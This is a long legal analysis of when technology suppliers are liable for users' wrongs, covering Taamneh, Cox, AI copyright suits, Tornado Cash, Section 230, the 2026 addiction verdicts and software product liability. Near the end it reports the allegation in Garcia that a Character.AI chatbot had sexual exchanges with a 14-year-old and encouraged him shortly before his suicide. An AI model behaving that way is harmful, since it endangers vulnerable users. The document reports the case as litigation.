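Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so the more help a person gives, the less proof they require of what he knew and wanted. Someone who helps only a little can still be liable if he clearly meant the wrong to succeed. In Halberstam v. Welch, Hamilton's help was so steady and odd that the court could infer she understood what Welch was doing. In Twitter v. Taamneh, the case against the social media companies was weak on both knowledge and help. The companies treated ISIS much like their other users, and the family did not allege that the gunman had ever used their platforms.

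The family's best argument was that the companies had done more than provide a place to post, because their recommendation algorithms showed ISIS videos to people likely to watch them. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, answered that the algorithms worked the same way for every kind of content. He reasoned that the companies had not written them for ISIS and had at most failed to intervene after switching them on.

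Thomas compared the companies to phone providers. The Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes him doubting that anyone would accuse a provider of abetting a drug deal, even if its conference-call feature "made the sale easier". The Mexico ruling's "ordinary merchant" comes from a warning in the same opinion, which Truth on the Market's *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) reproduces.

Thomas wrote that a supplier might still be liable if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous. He cited a 1943 case in which a drug company kept mailing morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any normal medical need. The law firm Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* discusses Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's short concurrence, in which she called the decision "narrow in important respects." An algorithm is easier to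 call indifferent when it sorts other people's videos than when it writes an answer to one user's question, and that difference is likely to matter in the aiding-and-abetting claims against OpenAI.

### Cox and the 163,000 notices

Sony won the Betamax case as a supplier, but three decades later it was on the copyright holders' side. In 2013 and 2014 its music division and other record companies sent Cox Communications, an American internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally. Cox gave subscribers thirteen chances, starting with polite requests. Ochoa reports that in those two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, slightly under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

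Cox had already lost its protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The Act shields internet providers from damages for their users' infringement only if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers and carry it out. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, had found that Cox did not meet this condition.

The Fourth Circuit later upheld the jury's finding that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, but ordered a new trial on damages. For more than fifty years, appeals courts had imposed this liability on anyone who knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. The Fourth Circuit rejected a separate theory, vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. Cox charged a flat monthly fee, so it earned nothing extra when subscribers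 pirated.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict. Writing for seven justices, Thomas held that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, as StreamCast had;
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, which means that the service has no substantial lawful use.

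Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though not very hard, and people use internet connections for many lawful purposes. Knowing that particular accounts were infringing and would probably do so again was not enough to make it liable. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies and online marketplaces over their users' infringement too.

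Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to those two routes. *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting, and she thought the majority had ruled them out without real explanation. She also thought the decision made the DMCA's protection obsolete, since providers would have little reason to qualify for protection from liability they no longer faced. Thomas answered that the DMCA only creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

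Sotomayor would have cleared Cox under the aiding-and-abetting test because Cox knew only which connection someone had used to infringe. The infringer might be anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers with thousands of users. This reasoning would give less protection to a company that had a separate account for every user and a record of every request. Under the majority's rule, such records would not be enough to make the company liable.

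Ochoa objects that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not tell which Betamax buyers would infringe, whereas Cox kept serving subscribers after learning that they were infringing. Cotropia and Gibson write in *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026) that the majority opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". From the technology industry's side, AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* reads the ruling as protecting companies even when their ongoing contact with users would let them monitor misuse.

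The best practical argument for the result is probably that losing internet access is too harsh a penalty for alleged copying, a point Ochoa accepts. The argument is weaker for a service that can refuse a single request without cutting the customer off, but the majority's rule covers such services too.

The rule may not reach far beyond copyright. Ochoa points to the Supreme Court's 1982 trademark test, which Thomas did not mention. Under that test, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a customer that it knows or has reason to know is infringing.

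### What Cox means for generative AI

Copyright owners make two claims against AI companies. The first is that the company itself copied their work, for instance by training a model on their books, and *Cox* does not settle that. The second is that the company is liable when a user generates something infringing, such as a picture of a studio's cartoon character to print on T-shirts. On the second claim, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) argues that because general-purpose AI tools have substantial lawful uses, a developer that does not steer its tool towards infringement should not be liable just for knowing that some users infringe. The firm warns that design choices and internal messages could still prove inducement.

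Some publishers hope the new test will help them. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that training a model to write text indistinguishable from an author's work might count as inducement, or as tailoring a service to infringement. That argument looks hard to win, because copyright does not protect an author's style and a program that writes well has many uses besides infringement.

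Several plaintiffs have dropped secondary liability claims against AI developers. Concord Music dropped its claims against Anthropic, and the *New York Times* abandoned its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The newspaper tried instead to accuse Microsoft of building a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designing it specifically to train OpenAI's models. That claim would have applied something like the tailoring test one step further back in the supply chain.

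In August Judge Sidney Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' older claims over users' infringement and refused to let them add new ones against Microsoft. He found that they had not shown good cause to amend their complaints, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Because that ground is procedural, another plaintiff may well try the theory behind the new claims from the start of a case.

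Film studios have done better. In May 2026 a federal judge in California let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed with both direct and secondary claims against the makers of Hailuo AI, a program that can generate near-perfect likenesses of their characters (Bloomberg Government, *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances*, 2026). Disney and Warner are also suing the image generator Midjourney. In August they argued that their complaint contained many allegations showing Midjourney's intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney replied that none of these allegations amounted to clear and affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

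The studios also pointed out that Midjourney had not addressed vicarious liability in its motion, and the Supreme Court left that doctrine unchanged in *Cox*. Cox was not vicariously liable because it charged a flat fee and the record companies had no evidence that customers chose its service in order to infringe. A company is probably at greater risk of liability if it charges for each image, or if its customers subscribe mainly to get pictures of famous characters.

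### Tornado Cash and control after release

The argument that a developer merely released a tool has also been tested in criminal law. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger for cryptocurrency. It pools users' deposits so that an observer cannot easily tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. People use it to keep their finances private, and North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen money. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to use.

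Some users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property". The developers had given up all power to alter the program's core pools in 2020. Nobody could change the pools or stop anyone from using them, so the court concluded that nobody owned them and they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling supports the tool defence only indirectly, because the court interpreted the word "property" and did not decide whether the developers were responsible for any laundering.

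Prosecutors in New York charged one of the developers, Roman Storm. He could no longer control the pools by then, but prosecutors argued that he and his partners ran a business around them, including the website many people used to reach them. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It deadlocked on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors may try him again on those.

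Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the allegation that Storm had failed to register the business, so his conviction rests on a rule against transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime or is meant to support it. Knowledge can be enough for liability under that rule, though after *Cox* it is not enough in copyright.

Storm's lawyers cited *Cox* when they asked the judge to dismiss the charges. Prosecutors replied in April 2026 that the decision was "inapposite" because Storm had taken no meaningful steps against illicit use, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). The cryptocurrency site 36Crypto reports that they also claimed Storm understated his control when theft victims contacted him, during a period when the platform's infrastructure was changed more than 250 times. Those changes make it harder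 for Storm to argue that he had no further role after releasing the program, though their number alone does not show that any of them could have stopped a theft.

### Intent, tailoring, knowledge and control

In copyright, a supplier's liability for users' infringement now depends mainly on its intent, and the best evidence of intent is usually what its staff wrote and how it advertised the product. A product with any substantial lawful use is not considered tailored to infringement. General-purpose products easily meet this test, but a program built only to reproduce one studio's characters might not.

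Specific knowledge means knowing that a particular customer is committing a particular wrong, and its weight varies by field. In copyright, it does not make a supplier contributorily liable unless the supplier also induced the infringement or tailored the product to it. In trademark law, it can be enough for liability if the supplier keeps supplying that customer. In aiding and abetting, it helps show that the supplier meant to assist, especially if the assistance was large or unusual.

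A supplier's control over a product after release rarely creates liability on its own. Cox could have disconnected more subscribers and Twitter could have removed more ISIS accounts, and both companies won. But control can support a vicarious copyright claim if the company profits directly from the infringement, and it makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know about the misuse. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download and run is in much the same position as Sony after selling a Betamax. A developer that runs the model on its own servers is closer to Cox, and may have much better records of what each user requested.

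## When does an online service stop being a neutral host?

Cox could not rely on Section 230, the American immunity statute for online services, because it does not affect intellectual property law. In most other disputes over what users post, such as defamation and negligence claims, it is usually the first defence a service raises. Congress passed it in 1996. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that an early online service called Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its boards, largely because Prodigy moderated them. CompuServe, a competitor that did not review its messages, had won a similar case in 1991. The rulings left services that moderated their boards in a worse legal position than those that did not, and Congress wanted to change that.

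### What the statute protects

Under the main provision of Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", such as a website, may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The Act defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information.

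Suppose a reader writes to a newspaper and falsely accuses a local builder of fraud. If the newspaper prints the letter, the builder can sue it as a publisher. If the reader posts the same words under an article on the newspaper's website, Section 230 protects the newspaper and the builder can sue only the reader. If one of the newspaper's own journalists repeats the accusation online, the newspaper is the content provider and Section 230 does not protect it.

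The hard cases are about what "in part" and "development" mean. A service and a user can both be content providers for the same post, so the service loses its protection if it helped to develop the unlawful material, even if the user started it. The Act does not define "development" or contain the word "neutral", although lawyers now often argue about neutrality in Section 230 cases.

### From Zeran to the drop-down menus

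In April 1995, a few days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call Ken Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and, at the peak, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was like a bookseller, who can be liable for a defamatory book after learning what is in it.

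The Fourth Circuit rejected this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the Act protected AOL even after Zeran complained. The judges worried that if a complaint were enough to create liability, hosts would find it safest to delete every post that anyone complained about. In *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Holmes calls the decision influential. Under *Zeran*, a host's knowledge is largely irrelevant, though it is central to aiding and abetting and to trademark law.

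In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), a prankster had made a dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, including her home address, by filling in a website's long questionnaire, much of it multiple choice. Carafano argued that the site had done more than host the profile, because its questionnaire made it a co-author. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the user had chosen every answer.

Five years later the same court, sitting with eleven judges, considered a questionnaire again and reached a different result. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Two fair housing groups said that it broke the laws against discrimination in housing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the court went through the site feature by feature:

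- **The questions.** To register, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Roommates.com had written these questions itself, so no other content provider was involved and the Act did not apply.
- **The menu answers.** Users also had to say whom they would live with, and the drop-down menus offered choices such as only straight men, only gay men or no men. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, quotes the court's finding that the site was "inducing third parties to express illegal preferences". The court treated it as a co-developer of the answers.
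- **Search and email alerts.** The site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw, so it could hide a room from a mother because she had children. The Act did not protect this either.
- **The comments box.** Users could add whatever they liked in an open text box, and some asked for housemates of a particular race or religion. The site stayed immune for these comments, since it had neither asked for them nor shaped them.

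The court's general rule was that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Providing "neutral tools" is not enough, even if people misuse them. For example, a dating site can make its users choose a sex and a religion from a menu, because choosing a date by those criteria is legal. But an editor who deleted the word "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork" would contribute materially, because the deletion would turn an innocent message into a libel.

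Material contribution is a better test than neutrality because a judge can apply it by finding the unlawful element and asking who supplied it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc*, noted that the majority used the phrase "neutral tools" five times without defining it. On a natural reading, a tool is neutral if it works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes, but the Roommates.com search system also fits that definition, since it applied one procedure to everybody. The court reinterpreted *Carafano* to fit its new material contribution test, reasoning that the dating site's questions were harmless and the falsehoods came entirely from the prankster.

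Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws do not cover a person's choice of housemate, so the site had not broken them. A service that loses Section 230 protection can still win if it has not broken the law it is accused of breaking.

### Claims about design

If a claim doesn't depend on anyone's post, the question of who developed the content doesn't arise. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at over 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used a feature of Snapchat, an app for sharing photos and videos, that displayed the user's speed on a picture. Many users believed that the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The parents sued the app's owner for negligent design.

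In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash proceed with a suit over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed on their pictures. The parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have met its duty by removing the feature without deleting or changing any user's message. The claim also didn't depend on anyone posting a picture, because the danger came from driving fast to take one. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent or had caused the deaths.

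Recommendation systems are a harder case because the alleged harm usually comes from the material they recommend. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two appeals court rulings that protected such systems in 2019. In the Second Circuit case, *Force v. Facebook*, victims of Hamas attacks said that Facebook had suggested the group's posts to users. The Ninth Circuit case, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, concerned a website that recommended discussion groups and sent notifications. A man had used it to find a heroin dealer and died because the drug contained fentanyl.

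The Third Circuit broke with other courts in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court had described a platform's compilation of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection was TikTok's own expression, it was not information from another content provider. The judges suggested that they might have decided differently if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

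But when a newspaper chooses which letters to print, it is both expressing itself and acting as a publisher. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of other people's material, so *Anderson* seems to remove protection from the activity that the Act names. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit took the more usual view that sorting and arranging posts is part of publishing them. The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting had said in that case that Facebook's algorithm helped to radicalise the gunman. The Supreme Court had agreed to settle the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but left it undecided after ruling in *Taamneh*.

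### The 2026 verdicts

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico decided against social media companies in cases based mainly on the companies' own designs or statements.

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health worse. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, because Section 230 covers the videos themselves. The jury answered a series of yes-or-no questions, none of which mentioned a particular video. It found in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube that the company had been negligent in designing or operating the platform. It also found that YouTube knew or should have known that the design or operation was dangerous to minors who used the platform in a "reasonably foreseeable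 manner", and that YouTube had failed to warn of a danger users would not notice. The jury found that the negligence and the failure to warn were each a substantial factor in harming Kaley.

The jury also found Meta negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with the punitive damages split into $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge denied a new trial in June and that Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

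Meta's best argument on appeal is probably one it already made to the trial judge. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* summarises it as a claim that Kaley was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms. Autoplay would do little harm if there were nothing worth watching. Its harm always involves somebody's video, whereas the speed feature in *Lemmon* was dangerous whatever other people posted. But YouTube could turn off autoplay for children without removing any videos, and a similar point persuaded the court in *Lemmon*. The appeal could reasonably go either way.

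New Mexico's case relied partly on Meta's own statements. According to The Durango Herald, the jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and used "unconscionable" trade practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty, $375 million, though the state had asked for more than five times as much.

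In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, most of it for mental health treatment. He found that Meta had created a public nuisance by using endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep teenagers on its platforms longer. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court over child* (2026). The 2005 Act ended New York City's public nuisance claim against the gun industry. No statute bars nuisance claims against social media companies in general, so Meta has to argue that this one is really about its users' posts.

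In October 2026 a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over its own statements, which had misled Facebook users about matters including privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *No corporation is too powerful*, reports that the jury had counted almost 44 million violations, which could have cost Meta $219 billion before the judge reduced the total.

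In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta and other companies in about 2,400 pending federal suits over addictive design. The companies wanted the court to rule that Section 230 also covers claims that they failed to warn users. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the judges thought the appeal came too soon. In their opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the judges wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit". A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset, but if the judge lets it continue, the company may have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence.

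EFF called this result absurd and contrary to the text. The objection has some force, because the statute says that "No cause of action may be brought" under a state law that conflicts with it. Meta has also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's similar claims proceed, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

### The European rule

European Union law also protects hosts, but on stricter conditions. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host is not liable for illegal material a customer stores with it if the host does not know the material is illegal and removes it quickly after finding out. Under this rule, AOL would have risked liability once Zeran called.

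In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice added a condition to the exemption from liability for hosts. The host's role must be neutral, meaning that its conduct is "merely technical, automatic and passive" and it neither knows about nor controls the data it stores. Google let advertisers pay to have their advertisements appear when someone searched for a chosen word, and sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton bags had chosen the brand's name. Neither charging for the service nor matching the advertiser's keyword to a search made Google's role active. However, the court told the French judges to consider any part Google had played in drafting the advertisement or choosing the keywords.

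*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) applied the test to an online marketplace where people sold counterfeit and unauthorised cosmetics. eBay could keep its protection if it only stored the offers and set the terms of its service. It would lose that protection for any offer it had helped to promote or whose presentation it had helped to improve. Even a neutral host would lose the protection if it knew of facts that should have made a careful business realise the offer was illegal.

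These were trademark disputes, which Section 230 does not cover, but the European rule applies to all illegal content. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, keeps this rule. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, repeat the distinction between neutral and active hosts. They also state that the protection does not cover information the service itself provides, and that recommending posts automatically is not enough to show specific knowledge of them. The Act also avoids the Prodigy problem, because a service does not lose its protection by searching for illegal content in good faith.

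The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks created by their design, including their recommendation systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties apply whether or not a platform is liable for any post. Plaintiffs in the American addiction suits are asking juries to impose similar duties case by case.

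### Is generated text someone else's content?

Advertisers, not Google, wrote the advertisements for imitation handbags. Meta now offers advertisers tools that arrange, rewrite and illustrate their advertisements, so American courts have begun to consider how the law treats a host that helps to write them.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta after scammers used his image in Facebook advertisements for fake investments. He argued that Meta's advertising software helped determine how the finished advertisements looked. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because whether the software contributed materially to the fraud was a question of fact.

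*Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) went further. Scammers had advertised a cheap Chinese stock on Facebook and Instagram to raise its price, and investors lost money. The investors said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's AI tool for generating advertising text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg gave the example of a user who asks for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns and receives new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The scammers had supplied the inspiration, he wrote, but "that language is still the creation of Meta". If the investors could prove this, Section 230 would not protect the company.

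On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a nearly identical suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' advertisements. He regarded the algorithms as neutral tools for distributing content that the scammers alone had written. The Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson* might well have led to a different answer. Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* offers one possible reading of *Bouck*, that the Act applies only in a limited way to newly generated material, as opposed to material that a system repeats word for word.

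Seeborg also had to decide whether Meta knew enough to have aided the fraud. Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no one at the company had looked at them. He found this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman complains that the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The complaint is fair, but it would be strange if such processing never counted, because a company could then avoid knowing about any fraud by automating its fraud checks.

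Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case in June 2026, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false advertisements, but that argument made the case about Meta's own false statements, which brought it under federal securities law. If the statements had not influenced the investors, they had no case. Another judge followed this reasoning in two similar suits in July. *Bouck* remains a clear statement of why generated text may fall outside Section 230, but it is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations.

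Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, criticise the ruling for treating Meta as the creator of the advertisements when it could have found only that Meta materially contributed to them. Someone who helps with another person's false advertisement is generally liable only if they knew about it or intended it, but a company can be directly liable for its own false advertising without knowledge or intent. The Supreme Court's demanding requirements in *Taamneh* and *Cox* concern help with someone else's wrong, so those decisions are much less useful to an AI company if a court decides that it made the unlawful statement itself.

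There is still a serious argument that Section 230 covers generative AI. The Act protects providers of "access software", which it defines to include tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. Congress evidently expected protected services to process other people's material, and a program that summarises ten restaurant reviews does something very like digesting them. Baran and colleagues add that a generative tool depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. That would make it a neutral tool like the Roommates.com comments box. The worry in *Zeran* also applies, because no company can check every answer before a user sees it, and a company liable for every answer might refuse to discuss any living person.

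The argument works best for output that stays close to its sources, such as a translation of a user's own message. If the message was defamatory in Spanish, the translation program did not make it so. The argument is weak when the program invents a claim. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the builder from the earlier example, and it replies, with no basis, that he went to prison for fraud. Neither the user nor any website said that. The definition of access software only shows that the company runs the right kind of service. The false statement must still come from another content provider, and here it did not. Even a summary that closely follows its source can fail for the same reason if the program drops a "not" and reverses the meaning.

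Supporters of immunity can reply that every sentence a model writes derives from other people's text in its training data, but this argument seems too broad, since it would also apply to a journalist's sentences, which draw on other people's writing. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the *Gonzalez* hearing that generated poetry and polemics go beyond choosing or digesting content and so are not protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that the law does not cover generative AI, although judges give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

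Courts may treat a company's internal use of AI differently. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal trial court that heard *Forrest* and *Bouck* held that a platform did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate users' posts, as Crowell & Moring explain. The software made decisions about users' posts and added no content of its own.

Chatbot makers have not always relied on Section 230. Character Technologies, sued over a teenager's suicide in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, based its early defence on free speech and on the claim that its chatbot was not a product. The suits over sexualised images from Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, involve both generating and hosting images, so Section 230 might protect X when a user uploads a picture but not when Grok generates the same picture. Section 230 is even less applicable to an AI agent that transfers money or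 deletes files, because a claim over the lost money need not treat anyone as a publisher or speaker.

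## Is software a product that can be defective?

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still needs a legal ground for making the company pay. Strict product liability is often the most attractive because it does not require proof of carelessness. But it covers only products, and American courts long treated software as something else. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that contract law and the agreement users accept before they start usually governed disputes over programs and games.

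### Mushroom guides and pilots' charts

The leading case on the limits of product liability is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify safe wild mushrooms, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not.

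The judges worried that under strict liability few people would write about cutting trees or keeping bees, because they would have to pay for every harmful mistake, including mistakes that no amount of care would have caught. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. Putnam had neither written nor edited this one. An AI developer plays a larger part in producing its chatbot's answers, so the ruling on negligence probably helps it less than the ruling on strict liability.

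In their best argument, the plaintiffs compared the book to an aeronautical chart. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The crew's chart, made by a company called Jeppesen, showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to use the same scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product. Four years later the court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

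*Winter* kept these rulings but confined them to technical instruments. The court compared a chart to a compass, which can injure its owner by pointing the wrong way and leading them over a cliff. It compared the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. The court added, in passing, that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be like a compass.

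This distinction is less clear than it looks, since the mushroom pickers relied on the book's descriptions much as a pilot relies on a chart. It works well enough for a navigation app that sends a driver the wrong way down a motorway, because the app is clearly comparable to a compass. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that is asked whether a mushroom in a photograph is edible. The chatbot answers in words, as the encyclopedia does, but the answer concerns one particular mushroom and the user expects to act on it at once, so *Winter* can support treating the chatbot as a product or not.

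### Licences and lost money

Even where software might count as a product, the licence often limits what a customer can recover. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a building contractor used an estimating program with a bug and bid $1.95 million less than it had intended. The maker had already sent a corrected version to some other customers with the same problem. The licence limited compensation to the price of the software, and the Washington Supreme Court enforced that limit.

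A licence protects a company much less when someone is hurt. American courts generally don't let a seller use standard terms to escape product liability for a personal injury, and a pedestrian hit by a car never agreed to its software licence. Mortenson's loss was purely financial, and strict product liability usually doesn't cover such losses even without a licence. It covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a Ninth Circuit case, a claim over car repair manuals failed because the plaintiff had lost only money, whether or not the manuals were products.

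Most software failures lose people money or time without injuring anyone, so this rule alone excludes many claims. For example, a firm whose AI purchasing agent ordered a thousand unwanted chairs would instead have to sue for breach of contract, or perhaps misrepresentation, and the licence would probably limit both claims.

Courts have given software inside a machine less protection from liability, because they treat the machine and its programs as one product. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the software controlling a Camry's throttle.

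### A risk score for judges

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) applied the older approach to an algorithm. In 2017 a gunman killed Christian Rodgers in New Jersey, and the police accused a man whom a judge had released a few days earlier to await trial. New Jersey judges use a formula called the Public Safety Assessment to estimate, from a defendant's age and record, how likely he is to miss court or commit another crime. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the formula, claiming that the formula was a defective product.

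The Third Circuit ruled against her because the foundation had not distributed the formula commercially, and because the formula was neither a physical object nor much like one. The court held that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, partly because strict liability for them would raise free speech problems.

The first reason does not help a company that sells its software. The second might help the seller of a program that advises a bank on whom to lend to, but it fits an AI agent badly, because an agent that makes a payment or deletes a file does more than recommend an action. The decision is also non-precedential, so it does not bind even the Third Circuit's own judges in later cases.

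### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, fictional heroes and therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives his mother Megan Garcia's account of what followed. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of the characters. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media.

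In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the chatbot character what it would say if he could come home right now. It encouraged him to do so, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others continue, including product liability, negligence and failure to warn. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway was deciding whether they would support the claims if Garcia proved them.

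Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway answered by separating the app's design from the ideas it expressed. She drew on a Florida case in which a person hit by a driver for Lyft, the ride-hailing company, said that Lyft's app distracted drivers. Lyft's app was a product for that claim because the claim did not depend on the ideas or expression in the app.

Some of Garcia's complaints were of the same kind. Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report a problem and did not let users exclude indecent content. It also gave its chatbots human mannerisms, such as typing "Uhm". Others concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

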